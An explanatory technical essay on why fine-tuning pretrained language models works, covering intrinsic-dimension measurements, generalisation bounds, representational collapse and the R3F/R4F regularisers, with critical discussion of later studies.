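# Armen Aghajanyan and Luke Zettlemoyer on why fine-tuning works

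## The puzzle of fine-tuning and the earlier idea of intrinsic dimension

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a particular task. A language model is a neural network, which turns text into numbers and performs a long series of arithmetic steps on them to produce an output. The output depends on the network's parameters (also called weights), the adjustable numbers used in each step. Developers usually set the parameters in two stages. They first pretrain the model on a very large body of general text, then fine-tune it on far fewer examples, often a few thousand, all of one task. Between August 2020 and January 2021, Armen Aghajanyan, Luke Zettlemoyer, Sonal Gupta and colleagues at Facebook wrote three papers about fine-tuning, one of which starts from the question of why it works at all.

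### One model and one task

RoBERTa-Large, for example, has 355 million parameters. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept the design of an earlier model, BERT, and trained it for longer on ten times as much text, 160 gigabytes instead of 16. Pretraining for both models picks 15% of the words or word pieces in a passage, blanks out most of them, and adjusts the parameters so that the network gives a higher probability to the original ones. Nobody has to label the text, so the supply is close to unlimited.

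In the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), the task is to recognise paraphrases. It has roughly 3,700 training pairs of sentences from online news, and human annotators marked each pair as equivalent in meaning or not. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) made it one of nine tasks in a benchmark for language understanding. Two other GLUE tasks often appear beside it. QQP (Quora Question Pairs) is also about paraphrase, but it uses questions from Quora and has about 364,000 training pairs. In RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with only 2,500 training pairs.

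A pretrained RoBERTa has no output that means "paraphrase", so researchers add a classification head, a small final layer. The model represents a pair of sentences as an internal vector of 1,024 numbers, and the head turns this vector into a score for yes and a score for no. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, counted 2,048 parameters in the head they put on BERT-Large, 0.0006% of the whole. The head starts from random values, and the rest of the model starts from its pretrained values. Training uses gradient descent. The program computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the scores are on a handful of training pairs, works out which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, moves each one a tiny step that way, and repeats. In full fine-tuning, all 355 million parameters can change.

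Researchers care about the score on pairs outside the training data. To measure it, they hold some examples back as a test set or, while they are still making choices, as a development set. MRPC's development set has about 400 pairs, and Liu and colleagues report a median score of 90.9 on it over five runs. A program that always answered yes would score about 68, since 68% of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases.

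### Why the result is puzzling

RoBERTa-Large has about 96,000 parameters for every training pair in MRPC, and the answers to all 3,700 pairs would fit into less than 500 bytes. With so many parameters, one would expect the network to memorize the answers and do badly on new pairs, and networks certainly can do that. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the true labels of a training set with random ones, and standard networks fitted them easily, with no change to their size or the training method. Because the labels were random, performance on the test set was at chance.

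Fine-tuning mostly does not end that way. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) trained BERT-Large on RTE for 20 passes through the data, until the training loss was close to zero, and accuracy on the development set did not fall. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer (2021) ask how "relatively vanilla gradient descent", without strong regularisation (extra constraints on the parameters), can tune hundreds of millions of parameters on hundreds or thousands of examples.

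Perhaps only the expectation was wrong. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) uses simple linear models to reproduce the good behaviour that people find odd in networks with more parameters than data. On this view, such models need a soft preference for some solutions over others, but no hard limit on what they can express. This removes much of the mystery but doesn't establish what to count instead of parameters. Training error is not an adequate measure either, since *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels still differed substantially on unseen inputs.

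### Results that changed with the seed

A second difficulty in 2020 was that fine-tuning results could depend heavily on the random seed, which determines the head's starting values and the order of the examples. Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only the seeds. Scores on MRPC had a standard deviation of about six points over 625 runs. Some runs scored close to what they would have got by always giving the more common answer. The best of the 625 runs scored 91.4, above RoBERTa's 90.9, though RoBERTa's score was the median of five runs.

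Mosbach and colleagues traced most of this to the optimisation. In failed runs on RTE, the gradients nearly vanished in the lower layers, and the loss hardly moved even on the training examples. So these runs had not failed by memorising the examples, as the number of parameters would lead one to expect. With only 1,000 training examples but as many training steps as on the full dataset, the spread was almost the same as on the full dataset, so the small number of examples was not itself the cause. Their remedy was to train for 20 passes instead of three and to restore a standard correction, missing from the original BERT recipe, that makes the first steps smaller. Over 25 seeds on MRPC, the average F1 score (a measure that balances missed paraphrases against false alarms) rose from 84.0 to 90.3, and the standard deviation fell from 3.9 to 0.8.

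Some variation remained, because runs with the same training loss still differed on new examples. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on MRPC with five seeds and got 90.34% on average, with a spread of about one point. One point on this development set is four sentence pairs, so a one-point gain from a single run is weak evidence for a new method. In a much larger model, with 35 billion parameters, the variation between seeds still exceeded the effect of every change of data or recipe that the researchers tried (*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 2026).

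### The three papers

Aghajanyan, at Facebook, is the first-named author of all three papers. Zettlemoyer worked both at Facebook AI and at the University of Washington, and had been one of the authors of RoBERTa. Sonal Gupta, also at Facebook, is a co-author of all three and stands last in the author list of two of them. (Anchit Gupta, who worked on the first and the third, is another person.)

*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, which Aghajanyan and Zettlemoyer wrote with Shrivastava and other colleagues, appeared in August 2020. It argued that ordinary fine-tuning erodes general-purpose information in a pretrained model's representations, and proposed a way to limit the damage that takes little computation. The intrinsic dimension paper followed in December 2020 and claimed that fine-tuning works because very few trained values are enough to specify a task to a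 pretrained model. *Muppet*, by Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues, appeared in January 2021. It proposed an extra stage of supervised training on about 50 datasets between pretraining and fine-tuning, both for RoBERTa and for BART, a pretrained model that can generate text. The intrinsic dimension paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in August 2021.

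### Training inside a random subspace

The central idea of that paper came from outside language modelling. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), Chunyuan Li, Heerad Farkhoor, Rosanne Liu and Jason Yosinski, working at Uber AI Labs, asked how many parameters a problem needs. They took a network of ordinary size and let its parameters change in only a few directions, rather than looking for the smallest network that could do the job.

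Call the number of parameters D and their starting values θ₀. The experimenter freezes θ₀, draws a random table of numbers P with D rows and d columns, and freezes that too. All that is left to train is a short list of d values, z, and the network runs with the parameters

θ = θ₀ + P z

The list z starts at zero, so training begins exactly at θ₀. Gradient descent then changes only z. Changing any one of its d values shifts all D parameters at once, in proportions fixed by the corresponding column of P. This is called random subspace training, and P is a random projection. The experimenter trains with a small d, notes the score, and starts again with a larger d until the score is good enough.

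An example with three parameters shows why training so few values can be enough. Suppose the task requires only that the parameters add up to 1. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) uses the general version of this task as its first example. The parameters start at (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), which add up to 0.4, and the random direction is (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). Training changes only z, the distance moved along that direction, so the sum is 0.4 + (5/3)z. It reaches 1 at z = 0.36, where the parameters are (0.74, −0.08, 0.34). Almost any other direction would also work, because a direction fails only if its three entries add up to zero, and the probability of drawing one like that at random is zero.

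Geometrically, the solutions form a flat plane in three-dimensional space, and a random line will cross a plane somewhere. If the first parameter must also equal 0.2, the solutions shrink to a line, which a random line will miss, so the task takes two trained values. In simple cases like these, the intrinsic dimension is the number of independent conditions a solution has to meet, regardless of the number of parameters. Li and colleagues write this as D = d + s, where D is the number of parameters, d is the intrinsic dimension, and s is the dimension of the set of solutions. Their toy problem divides 1,000 parameters into ten groups and prescribes the sum of each group, so its intrinsic dimension is 10.

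Real networks rarely reach a loss of exactly zero, so Li and colleagues accepted as a solution any network that reached 90% of the score it gets when all its parameters are trained. The smallest d that reaches this threshold is d90. If full training gives 85% accuracy, the threshold is 0.9 × 85 = 76.5%. They had tried requiring the full score, but the measured dimension then varied widely and could be nearly as high as D, because it depended on tiny differences in accuracy. Some tolerance seems unavoidable. Araya and colleagues define intrinsic dimension strictly, as the smallest d at which a random plane of that dimension is certain to meet the set of solutions, and they prove that any bounded set of solutions has the full dimension D under this definition.

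The tolerance has a noticeable drawback on MRPC. RoBERTa scores 90.9 with full fine-tuning, and 90 per cent of that is about 82, but a model that learns nothing and always answers yes already scores 68. A run can therefore reach the d90 mark with about 14 of the 23 points that full fine-tuning gains over that baseline.

Li and colleagues first measured intrinsic dimension on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. A plain network with 199,210 parameters passed the 90% mark at a d of about 750, or 0.4% of the parameter count. Across 20 networks of different widths and depths, the number of parameters varied by a factor of 24, but d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33, so the extra parameters had mostly added more ways to solve the task.

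Their experiment with shuffled labels bears more directly on the puzzle. The largest of these networks, with 959,610 parameters, had a d90 of about 750 on the true labels. When Li and colleagues randomly shuffled the training labels, the same network needed about 190,000 trained values to memorise them. They measured this by accuracy on the training set, because random labels can't be predicted for new images. The number of parameters was the same in both cases, but d90 was about 250 times larger with the shuffled labels.

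These are small networks and easy images, and 90% is a modest score on MNIST. Li and colleagues checked whether tiny networks with the same number of trainable parameters could do as well when all their parameters were trained. For plain networks like this one, they mostly could not. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, Li and colleagues could not get a reliable figure for a network of 1.2 million parameters, but they found that d90 was above 500,000. Whether intrinsic dimension is low therefore has to be measured case by case. Each measurement is also an upper estimate, because the directions are random and fewer might be enough if they were well chosen.

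Li and colleagues had started from random weights. To study fine-tuning, Aghajanyan and colleagues instead set θ₀ to the weights of a pretrained model. With this choice, z = 0 corresponds to the pretrained model before it has seen the task, and d90 measures how much the task requires beyond what pretraining has already supplied.

### A different quantity with the same name

"Intrinsic dimension" has an older meaning in the study of data. Points along a curled wire in a room have three coordinates each, but a single number, the distance along the wire, locates any of them, so the set has dimension one. Researchers estimate this dimension for datasets and for the representations inside a model. *Less is More* (2025) estimates it for the vectors that RoBERTa-Base computes for words in context, using the distances from each vector to its two nearest neighbours. After fine-tuning on a set of dialogues,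 the dimension fell clearly for text from those dialogues but hardly at all for text from Wikipedia or Reddit.

A measurement of this kind involves no training in a subspace and does not count the parameters that have to change. Li and colleagues had already separated the two ideas. A description of a dataset has to cover the inputs and grows with the dataset, whereas their own figure concerns only the rule that maps an input to its label and may stop growing at some point. *Less is More* makes a similar distinction in its survey of earlier work, noting that Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer's measure applies to the space of a model's parameters and its own to the space of the vectors that the model computes from text.

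## Intrinsic dimension: how few numbers fine-tuning needs

Subspace training uses a random table P, which for RoBERTa-Large and 1,000 trained values would take up 1.42 terabytes, a thousand times as much as the model itself. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* avoids storing the table by using the Fastfood transform, a kind of projection that Li and colleagues had already tried.

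### How the measurement works

Fastfood builds the projection as a product of simple steps, M = HGΠHB. B flips the signs of the values at random, Π shuffles their order, and G multiplies each one by a random number drawn from a bell curve. H is a Hadamard matrix, which contains only +1 and −1 and mixes the values together. A fast algorithm can do this mixing in roughly D log d operations. A single random seed can regenerate all the random parts, so storing a fine-tuned task means keeping the d trained values and the seed, and reusing the pretrained weights.

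Aghajanyan and colleagues also changed the method itself. A plain projection takes no account of layers, although earlier work suggested that different layers of these models specialise in different things. In their structure-aware variant (SAID), each layer i has its own learned scale λᵢ:

θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ (P z)ᵢ

Training can then make large changes in some layers and small ones in others. The scales come out of the same budget: with m layers, m of the d trained values are scales and only d − m go through the projection. (Since the scales multiply the other values, the reachable parameters no longer form a flat plane, so this is a slight departure from the original definition.)

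For each of four models and two tasks, they trained with 100 settings of d between 10 and 10,000, trying four learning rates for each setting. They also included the classification head in the projection, because its own parameters, 2,048 for BERT-Large, would otherwise have far outnumbered those counted in the smallest results. The table gives the resulting d90 values.

| Model | MRPC, SAID | MRPC, plain | QQP, SAID | QQP, plain |
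|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

Training 207 values, fewer than one for every million parameters, is enough for RoBERTa-Large to reach the threshold on MRPC. The layer scales help in seven of the eight comparisons and make no difference in the other. The values 774, 896, 1,037, 1,200, 1,389, 1,608 and 1,861 all occur in the table and lie about 16% apart, so the search seems to have used steps of that size, and a difference of one step between two models means little. Like all measurements with random directions, the figures are upper estimates.

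The paper builds an explanation of fine-tuning on these measurements. It has four premises:

1. Given a pretrained model, ordinary language tasks have a low intrinsic dimension.
2. Pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension, so d measures how short a description of the task can be, for someone who already has the model.
3. A low d implies good generalisation: after training on m examples, the excess error on new ones is of order √(d/m).
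4. Ordinary fine-tuning, which may change every parameter, finds solutions of this kind anyway.

### What the 90% bar asks for

How impressive the 207 figure is depends on how hard the d90 threshold is to reach. On MRPC, reaching it takes only about 14 of the 23 points that full fine-tuning gains over always guessing the more common answer, or 60% of the gain. On QQP, where about 63% of the pairs are not paraphrases and full fine-tuning scores about 92, it takes 68% of the gain. A threshold at 90% of the gain on MRPC would be 88.6, and we can't tell from the published d90 how many values a model would need to reach that score.

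How fast the number rises with the bar is partly a matter of geometry, which Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, tried to work out in advance. Near a solution, the loss typically rises steeply in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. A random subspace only has to get the steep directions right. The simplest version of their estimate adds up one term for each direction i:

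d ≈ Σ λᵢR² / (λᵢR² + 2ε)

Here λᵢ is the curvature of the loss in that direction (not the layer scale above), R is the distance from the starting point to the solution, and ε is the extra loss one will accept. A steep direction adds nearly 1 to the sum and a flat one nearly 0. A stricter bar means a smaller ε, so more directions count as steep.

This version is conservative, and in controlled tests it gave 1.1 to 17.5 times the dimension needed. A more exact version also uses the direction of the solution. For three small image networks, each with two starting points, it came within 1% of the measured dimension, though both the prediction and the measurement used a simplified, bowl-shaped model of the loss. In real training runs on two of these networks, Cheng and colleagues varied the accepted extra loss by a factor of 20, and the required dimension changed by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.6,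 which suggests that the result doesn't depend heavily on where the bar is set.

On ResNet-18, a larger image network, they reached the first target for CIFAR-10 images with about 6,000 trained values. When they tuned the fully trained network better, its loss fell below what they could reach with any dimension they had tried. In a separate comparison with more data and matched tuning, training about a million values, 9.4% of the parameters, matched the accuracy of full training. The network started from random weights, so these numbers do not carry over to fine-tuning, but they show that matching full training can take many more trained values than reaching a lower target.

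The only language model in the same study is bert-tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters. Cheng and colleagues froze its word embeddings and fine-tuned it to tell positive from negative film reviews. Half the runs came close to the training loss of full fine-tuning with 1,792 or 2,560 trained values, depending on the projection, which is 0.43% or 0.62% of the unfrozen parameters. This criterion differs from d90, but the dimension is still low. They did not test their predictor on this model, and they warn against extending the result to large ones. The first premise looks sound in the loose sense that training a few thousand values can achieve much of what full fine-tuning does, but the figure of 207 comes from an easy threshold on one small task.

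### Pretraining, model size and short descriptions

To test the claim about pretraining, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured d90 every 10,000 steps on six datasets. d90 fell steadily on all six, although the model never saw those datasets in pretraining. Easier tasks, such as judging whether a Yelp review is positive, had a lower d90 throughout than ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool such models. They set the 90% threshold for each checkpoint from that checkpoint's own performance under full fine-tuning. The threshold therefore rose as the model improved, which makes the fall in d90 more convincing.

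They interpret d as a description length. A fully fine-tuned copy of RoBERTa-Large takes 1.4 gigabytes, but anyone who already has the pretrained model can specify the MRPC version with 207 values and a seed, which take less than a kilobyte. In this interpretation, pretraining learns a code in which common language tasks have short descriptions, and better models make those descriptions shorter.

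The formula from Cheng and colleagues suggests one way this could happen, because the distance R appears in every term. If a direction contributes 0.5 to the sum and pretraining halves the distance to the solution, the contribution drops to 0.2. Araya and colleagues prove a related result, that adding solutions can never raise the intrinsic dimension. But their definition also positions the random plane by chance, so it describes training from scratch better than fine-tuning, where the advantage comes entirely from the starting point.

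The claim that larger models need fewer values has weaker support. Aghajanyan and colleagues measured d90 on MRPC for existing models from eight families, up to the three-billion-parameter T5, and found a strong downward trend. But these models differ in training data and pretraining method as well as size. The researchers say the right experiment would train one design at many sizes, but they lacked the resources to do it. Their first table contains two fairer comparisons, BERT-Base with BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Base with RoBERTa-Large, and d90 falls with size in seven of the eight pairs. The exception is BERT on MRPC with the plain projection, where d90 rises from 1,861 to 2,493. RoBERTa-Base also needs fewer values than BERT-Large in three of the four columns and the same number in the other, although BERT-Large is nearly three times its size, so the quality of pretraining can outweigh the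 number of parameters.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, come closer to the missing experiment. They added small random changes to all the weights of models from one family, Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and counted how often the changed model did better on a task without any training. The share of changes that helped rose steadily with size under several definitions of "better". A change that helped on one task tended to hurt on others. They also developed a method that tries a few thousand random changes, keeps the best 50, and has those 50 models vote on each answer. The method doesn't help the smallest models or a network without pretraining.

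Some of what these changes fix is only formatting. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 19.0% of the test questions became correct only because the answer was now in the required format, while another 12.3% had wrong answers before and right ones after. This fits the description-length reading fairly well, since "put the answer after the marker" is a short instruction. A rough count, which is not in the paper, also supports that reading, since specifying which 50 of the 3,000 changes tried in that experiment were chosen takes about 45 bytes.

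Results on reasoning are more mixed. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of Google's Gemma-3 model on GSM8K, using 14 styles of worked solution for the same problems. For each style they looked for the smallest LoRA that reached a set training accuracy, rather than using random projections. (LoRA keeps the original weights frozen and adds a small trained matrix to each of the chosen weight matrices.) They conclude that the larger model compresses good styles better. Yet in nine of the 14 styles, the model with 4 billion parameters needed more trained values than the one with 1 billion. With no reasoning steps, the smaller model needed 119 million and the larger one 5.2 billion. But the larger model also had to reach a much higher training accuracy, 63.0% against 24.3%, so the results don't reliably show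 whether intrinsic dimension rises or falls with size. It seems to be common for it to fall with size where pretraining has prepared the model for the task, and it may well rise where pretraining hasn't.

### From few values to good generalisation

The argument for generalisation depends on counting the possible models. Suppose someone fixes a list of N models in advance and then uses m training examples to pick one. A bad model may do well on those examples by luck, and a longer list makes this more likely to happen for at least one bad model. By a standard result, the error on new examples exceeds the training error by at most √(ln N / (2m)), apart from a small term for confidence.

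If each of d trained values can take r settings, the list has rᵈ models, and the limit becomes

√(d ln r / 2m)

The number of parameters D does not appear in the bound, because the pretrained weights and the random projection were fixed before anyone looked at the training examples and so add nothing to the length of the list. Aghajanyan and colleagues derive their version from a theorem that Arora and colleagues proved in 2018, and they state it as √(d/m), without the constants.

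They do not put numbers into it, so the following calculations are not theirs. A 16-bit value has 65,536 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of 65,536 is 11.09.

- For MRPC, with d = 207 and m = 3,700, the limit is √(207 × 11.09 / 7,400) ≈ 0.56.
- For QQP, with d = 774 and m = 364,000, it is √(774 × 11.09 / 728,000) ≈ 0.11.

On QQP the bound is useful. It guarantees at most about 11 percentage points more error than in training, and guessing is wrong 37% of the time. On MRPC it is useless, because even a model with a perfect training score could be wrong on 56% of new pairs, while a program that always answers yes is wrong on only 32%. The bound is so weak there because the 207 values take 3,312 bits to write down, hardly fewer than the 3,700 bits needed to list the answers to all 3,700 training pairs. MRPC would need about 115,000 pairs to bring the limit on extra error down to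 10 points. The bound therefore does almost nothing to explain why fine-tuning works with a few thousand examples, which was the original puzzle.

Later work tightened such bounds, mainly by shrinking the description further. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Lotfi and colleagues trained in a subspace and also stored each value in fewer bits. With 2 bits per value, the MRPC limit would be 0.20, if rounding didn't lower the score. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that even an ordinary LoRA is too large for a useful bound, and goes as far as training a single value. The general form of the formula appears to be right. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) proves that for one kind of LoRA, the gap grows with the square root of the ratio of rank to number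 of examples, and that no better rate is possible in general.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also offer direct evidence from the checkpoints of their own RoBERTa, where a lower d90 went with higher accuracy on new examples and a smaller gap between training and test scores. But longer pretraining alone could cause all three, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of d.

The reasoning study is more useful here because Prasad and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the training answers. Answer styles that needed fewer trained values tended to give better accuracy on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the larger model and 0.75 for the smaller (1 would be a perfect match in order). Solution length was a much weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.24. When half of the solutions in one style led to wrong answers, the number of values needed rose from 3.9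 million to 2.7 billion, and accuracy fell from 32.6% to 20.6%. However, the number of values needed and the test accuracy are not fully independent. All the styles had to reach the same training accuracy, and a style that is easier to learn will reach it with a smaller adapter and will probably also score higher on the test.

### Whether ordinary fine-tuning finds such solutions

The bound covers only models trained in the subspace, as Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge. They add that nobody had yet shown that standard gradient descent works in such a space, although they believed experiments suggested it does. Most people who fine-tuned RoBERTa changed all 355 million parameters, so the bound does not cover their models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) raises a similar objection to this whole family of results, that a bound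 for a compressed model may not hold for the original.

Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, ran full fine-tuning on BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base, saved the weights after each pass through the data, and computed the main directions in which each layer's weights had moved. They then trained again from the pretrained weights, letting each layer move only within those directions, 32 of them for most tasks. The results for RoBERTa-Base were as follows.

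| What the 12 main layers may do | MRPC | Average of eight GLUE tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Change freely | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Move in 32 directions per layer from the earlier run | 87.2 | 84.4 |
| Move in 32 random directions per layer | 68.4 | 71.1 |
| Stay frozen | 68.4 | 57.0 |

(The averages use 64 directions per layer for one large task, MNLI.) On MRPC, the random directions did no better than guessing. This agrees with the model's d90 of 896, since 32 directions in each of 12 layers make only 384. With well-chosen directions, 384 were nearly enough to match full fine-tuning, a much stricter test than the 90% threshold. Training changed more than 384 values in total, because the word embeddings and the classification head could still change freely. But they could also change freely in the frozen condition, which gained nothing on MRPC.

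This is good evidence that small subspaces with good solutions exist, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning "happens" in them. Any 32 points fit into a space of 32 dimensions, and the directions came from a run that had already solved the task, so a good solution was bound to lie in or very near the subspace. Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test, with one saved model from each of the eight tasks and only eight directions per layer. The average score was 85.8 when the task's own saved model was included, 75.6 when it was left out, and 60.0 with eight random directions. Other tasks therefore supply some useful directions, but much of the benefit comes from including a model already trained on the task.

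This result is also hard to combine with the bound, because the counting argument works only if the subspace is fixed before anyone looks at the training examples. A random projection meets that condition, but directions taken from a fine-tuning run depend on the examples, so a fair description of the model would have to include them. That would add 32 directions for every layer, each with about seven million numbers. The bound therefore does not cover the subspaces in which ordinary fine-tuning has been shown to move.

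## Representational collapse and pre-finetuning

*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* argued that ordinary fine-tuning changes a pretrained model too much. It appeared four months before the result that language tasks have low intrinsic dimension, which suggests that fine-tuning needs to change very little in the model.

### What collapse means

Aghajanyan and colleagues define representational collapse as the loss of general-purpose information from a pretrained model's representations during fine-tuning. For example, RoBERTa's vector for a sentence reflects the sentence's topic, grammar, tone and much else. After fine-tuning on film reviews, the vector may reflect little more than whether the writer liked the film.

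Catastrophic forgetting is an older and narrower idea than representational collapse. It occurs when a network learns a second task and gets worse at the first. Collapse is a decline in how useful the representations are for many tasks, including ones the model has never trained on. Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, treating collapse as a loss of expressive power regardless of performance on the pretraining task.

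This makes collapse hard to measure. The distance between the old and new vectors isn't a reliable measure, because adding the same constant to every vector changes the distance without losing any information.

### R3F and R4F

The proposed remedy, R3F (Robust Representations through Regularized Finetuning), adds one term to the training loss. For each example, the program runs the input through the model and gets a probability for each possible answer. It then adds a little random noise to the vectors that stand for the words, runs the model again, and compares the two sets of probabilities, p and q. The total loss is

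task loss + λ [KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)]

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so adding the values for both orders makes the comparison symmetric. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the model gives two sentences a 90% probability of being paraphrases, and 80% once the noise is added. The symmetric divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.081. If the sentences are paraphrases, the task loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, so with λ = 1 the penalty increases the loss by about three quarters. The actual noise, with a typical size of 0.00001, was far too small to cause such a change. Training also used dropout, which switches off a random 10% of a network's internal values at every pass. Unless both passes shared a dropout pattern, dropout probably caused most of the difference between p and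 q.

R4F also divides each of the classification head's weight matrices by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector, so the scores can't move further than the representation does. The aim is to control the representations by controlling the outputs. This control is loose, because a head that turns 1,024 numbers into two scores ignores most directions in which the representation could change. Neither penalty compares the model with its pretrained version.

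The idea comes from trust-region methods, which limit how much each training step changes a model's behaviour. Jiang and colleagues had already applied it to fine-tuning in SMART, published in 2019. SMART uses an adversarial search to find the small change to the input that alters the output most, then penalises that difference in output. Each step of the search takes an extra forward pass (running the model) and an extra backward pass (computing the gradients). R3F needs two forward passes and one backward pass per training step. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, each training step takes as much compute as 3 forward passes in ordinary training, 4 in R3F and at least 6 in SMART.

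| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | R3F | R4F |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC accuracy, RoBERTa-Large, median of ten seeds | 84.4 | 91.2 | 90.1 |
| XNLI accuracy, XLM-R Large, average of 15 languages | 80.9 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| Reddit TIFU summaries, BART, ROUGE-1 | 24.2 | 30.3 | – |

(ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. R4F does not apply to BART here, because there is no separate head to limit.)

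R3F's gain on MRPC depends heavily on the baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning reached a median of 89.1 with longer training and the corrected optimiser, which Mosbach and colleagues also recommended. Liu and colleagues had reported 90.9 for the same model. In the best of ten runs, R3F scored 91.6 and the improved ordinary recipe 91.1, a difference of two sentence pairs. R3F therefore seems to have helped mostly by preventing poor runs.

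XNLI tests for lost knowledge more directly, because the model learns the task from English examples and then has to do it in other languages. R4F gained half a point on average but lost 1.2 points in Swahili. In summarization, the gain is much larger on Reddit posts than on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, where BART's ROUGE-1 score rose only from 44.16 to 44.38.

### What the probes can show

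The evidence for collapse comes from three probing experiments with RoBERTa. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one task, froze it, and trained a linear layer on top for another. This layer can only use information that is already easy to extract from the representations.

- They fine-tuned on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, and probed six other GLUE tasks. R3F or R4F gave the best result on every task, and ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the alternatives throughout.
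- They fine-tuned on SST-2, then on QNLI, QQP and RTE in turn, and probed SST-2 after each stage. With ordinary fine-tuning the SST-2 probe got worse along the chain, and with their method it varied much less.
- They went round the same four tasks three times, probing the next task in line before training on it. R4F retained more from one cycle to the next.

The chain that returns to SST-2 tests something close to catastrophic forgetting, since it tracks performance on one earlier task. The first experiment fits the definition of collapse better.

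Aghajanyan and colleagues conclude that collapse leads to worse generalisation, but their experiments show only that the two occur together. R3F could improve the target score directly, by making the model less sensitive to small disturbances, and could separately preserve other information. To show that collapse causes worse generalisation, researchers would have to reduce collapse while holding everything else about the training fixed, or improve the scores without reducing collapse.

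Razdaibiedina and colleagues came close to the latter by accident. They repeated the probing test on a larger scale, using BERT-Large, eight fine-tuning tasks and 12 other tasks for each set of probes. Their method, REPINA, directly penalises the distance between the fine-tuned representations and the pretrained ones. One version compares the vectors as they are. The other first passes the fine-tuned vectors through a small network, so that it doesn't penalise harmless changes such as a shift or a rotation.

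| Method | Average probe score | Average score on the 13 tasks themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Improved ordinary fine-tuning | 39.4 | 81.2 |
| R3F | 38.5 | 82.5 |
| REPINA, direct comparison | 48.1 | 84.0 |
| REPINA, through a small network | 47.1 | 84.4 |

(The task averages combine the published scores, which use several metrics.)

R3F did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the probes, and was ahead on only three of the eight starting tasks. Razdaibiedina and colleagues also measured how widely the representations spread out, and found R3F level with ordinary fine-tuning. But R3F's average score on the tasks themselves was 1.4 points higher, with most of the gain coming from a single dataset, SciTail. So R3F can apparently help without reducing collapse. REPINA improved both measures, as one would expect if collapse does harm, but like R3F it constrains training, which could help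 for other reasons.

The claim that R3F prevents collapse has failed its most extensive test, though the test isn't decisive. Razdaibiedina and colleagues were testing a rival method, and in their main experiments they used one learning rate for everything, whereas the original work set it separately for each task.

### Forgetting in larger models

Since 2025, researchers have mostly measured forgetting by what a model can still do. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program scores the model's own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. When the two methods produced similar gains on the new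 task, RL left the model's old abilities almost intact, while SFT weakened them.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image experiment. In the image experiment, changes in the internal activations explained only 52% to 55%. This doesn't rule out collapse, because those changes were measured by raw distance, which Aghajanyan and colleagues had rejected as a measure.

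In the image experiment, many labels counted as correct, and Shenfeld and colleagues could work out which were closest to the network's existing predictions. Training on those labels with SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. This suggests that the answers a model trains on matter more than the algorithm. RL trains the model on answers it already tends to give, while SFT may push it towards answers it would rarely give.

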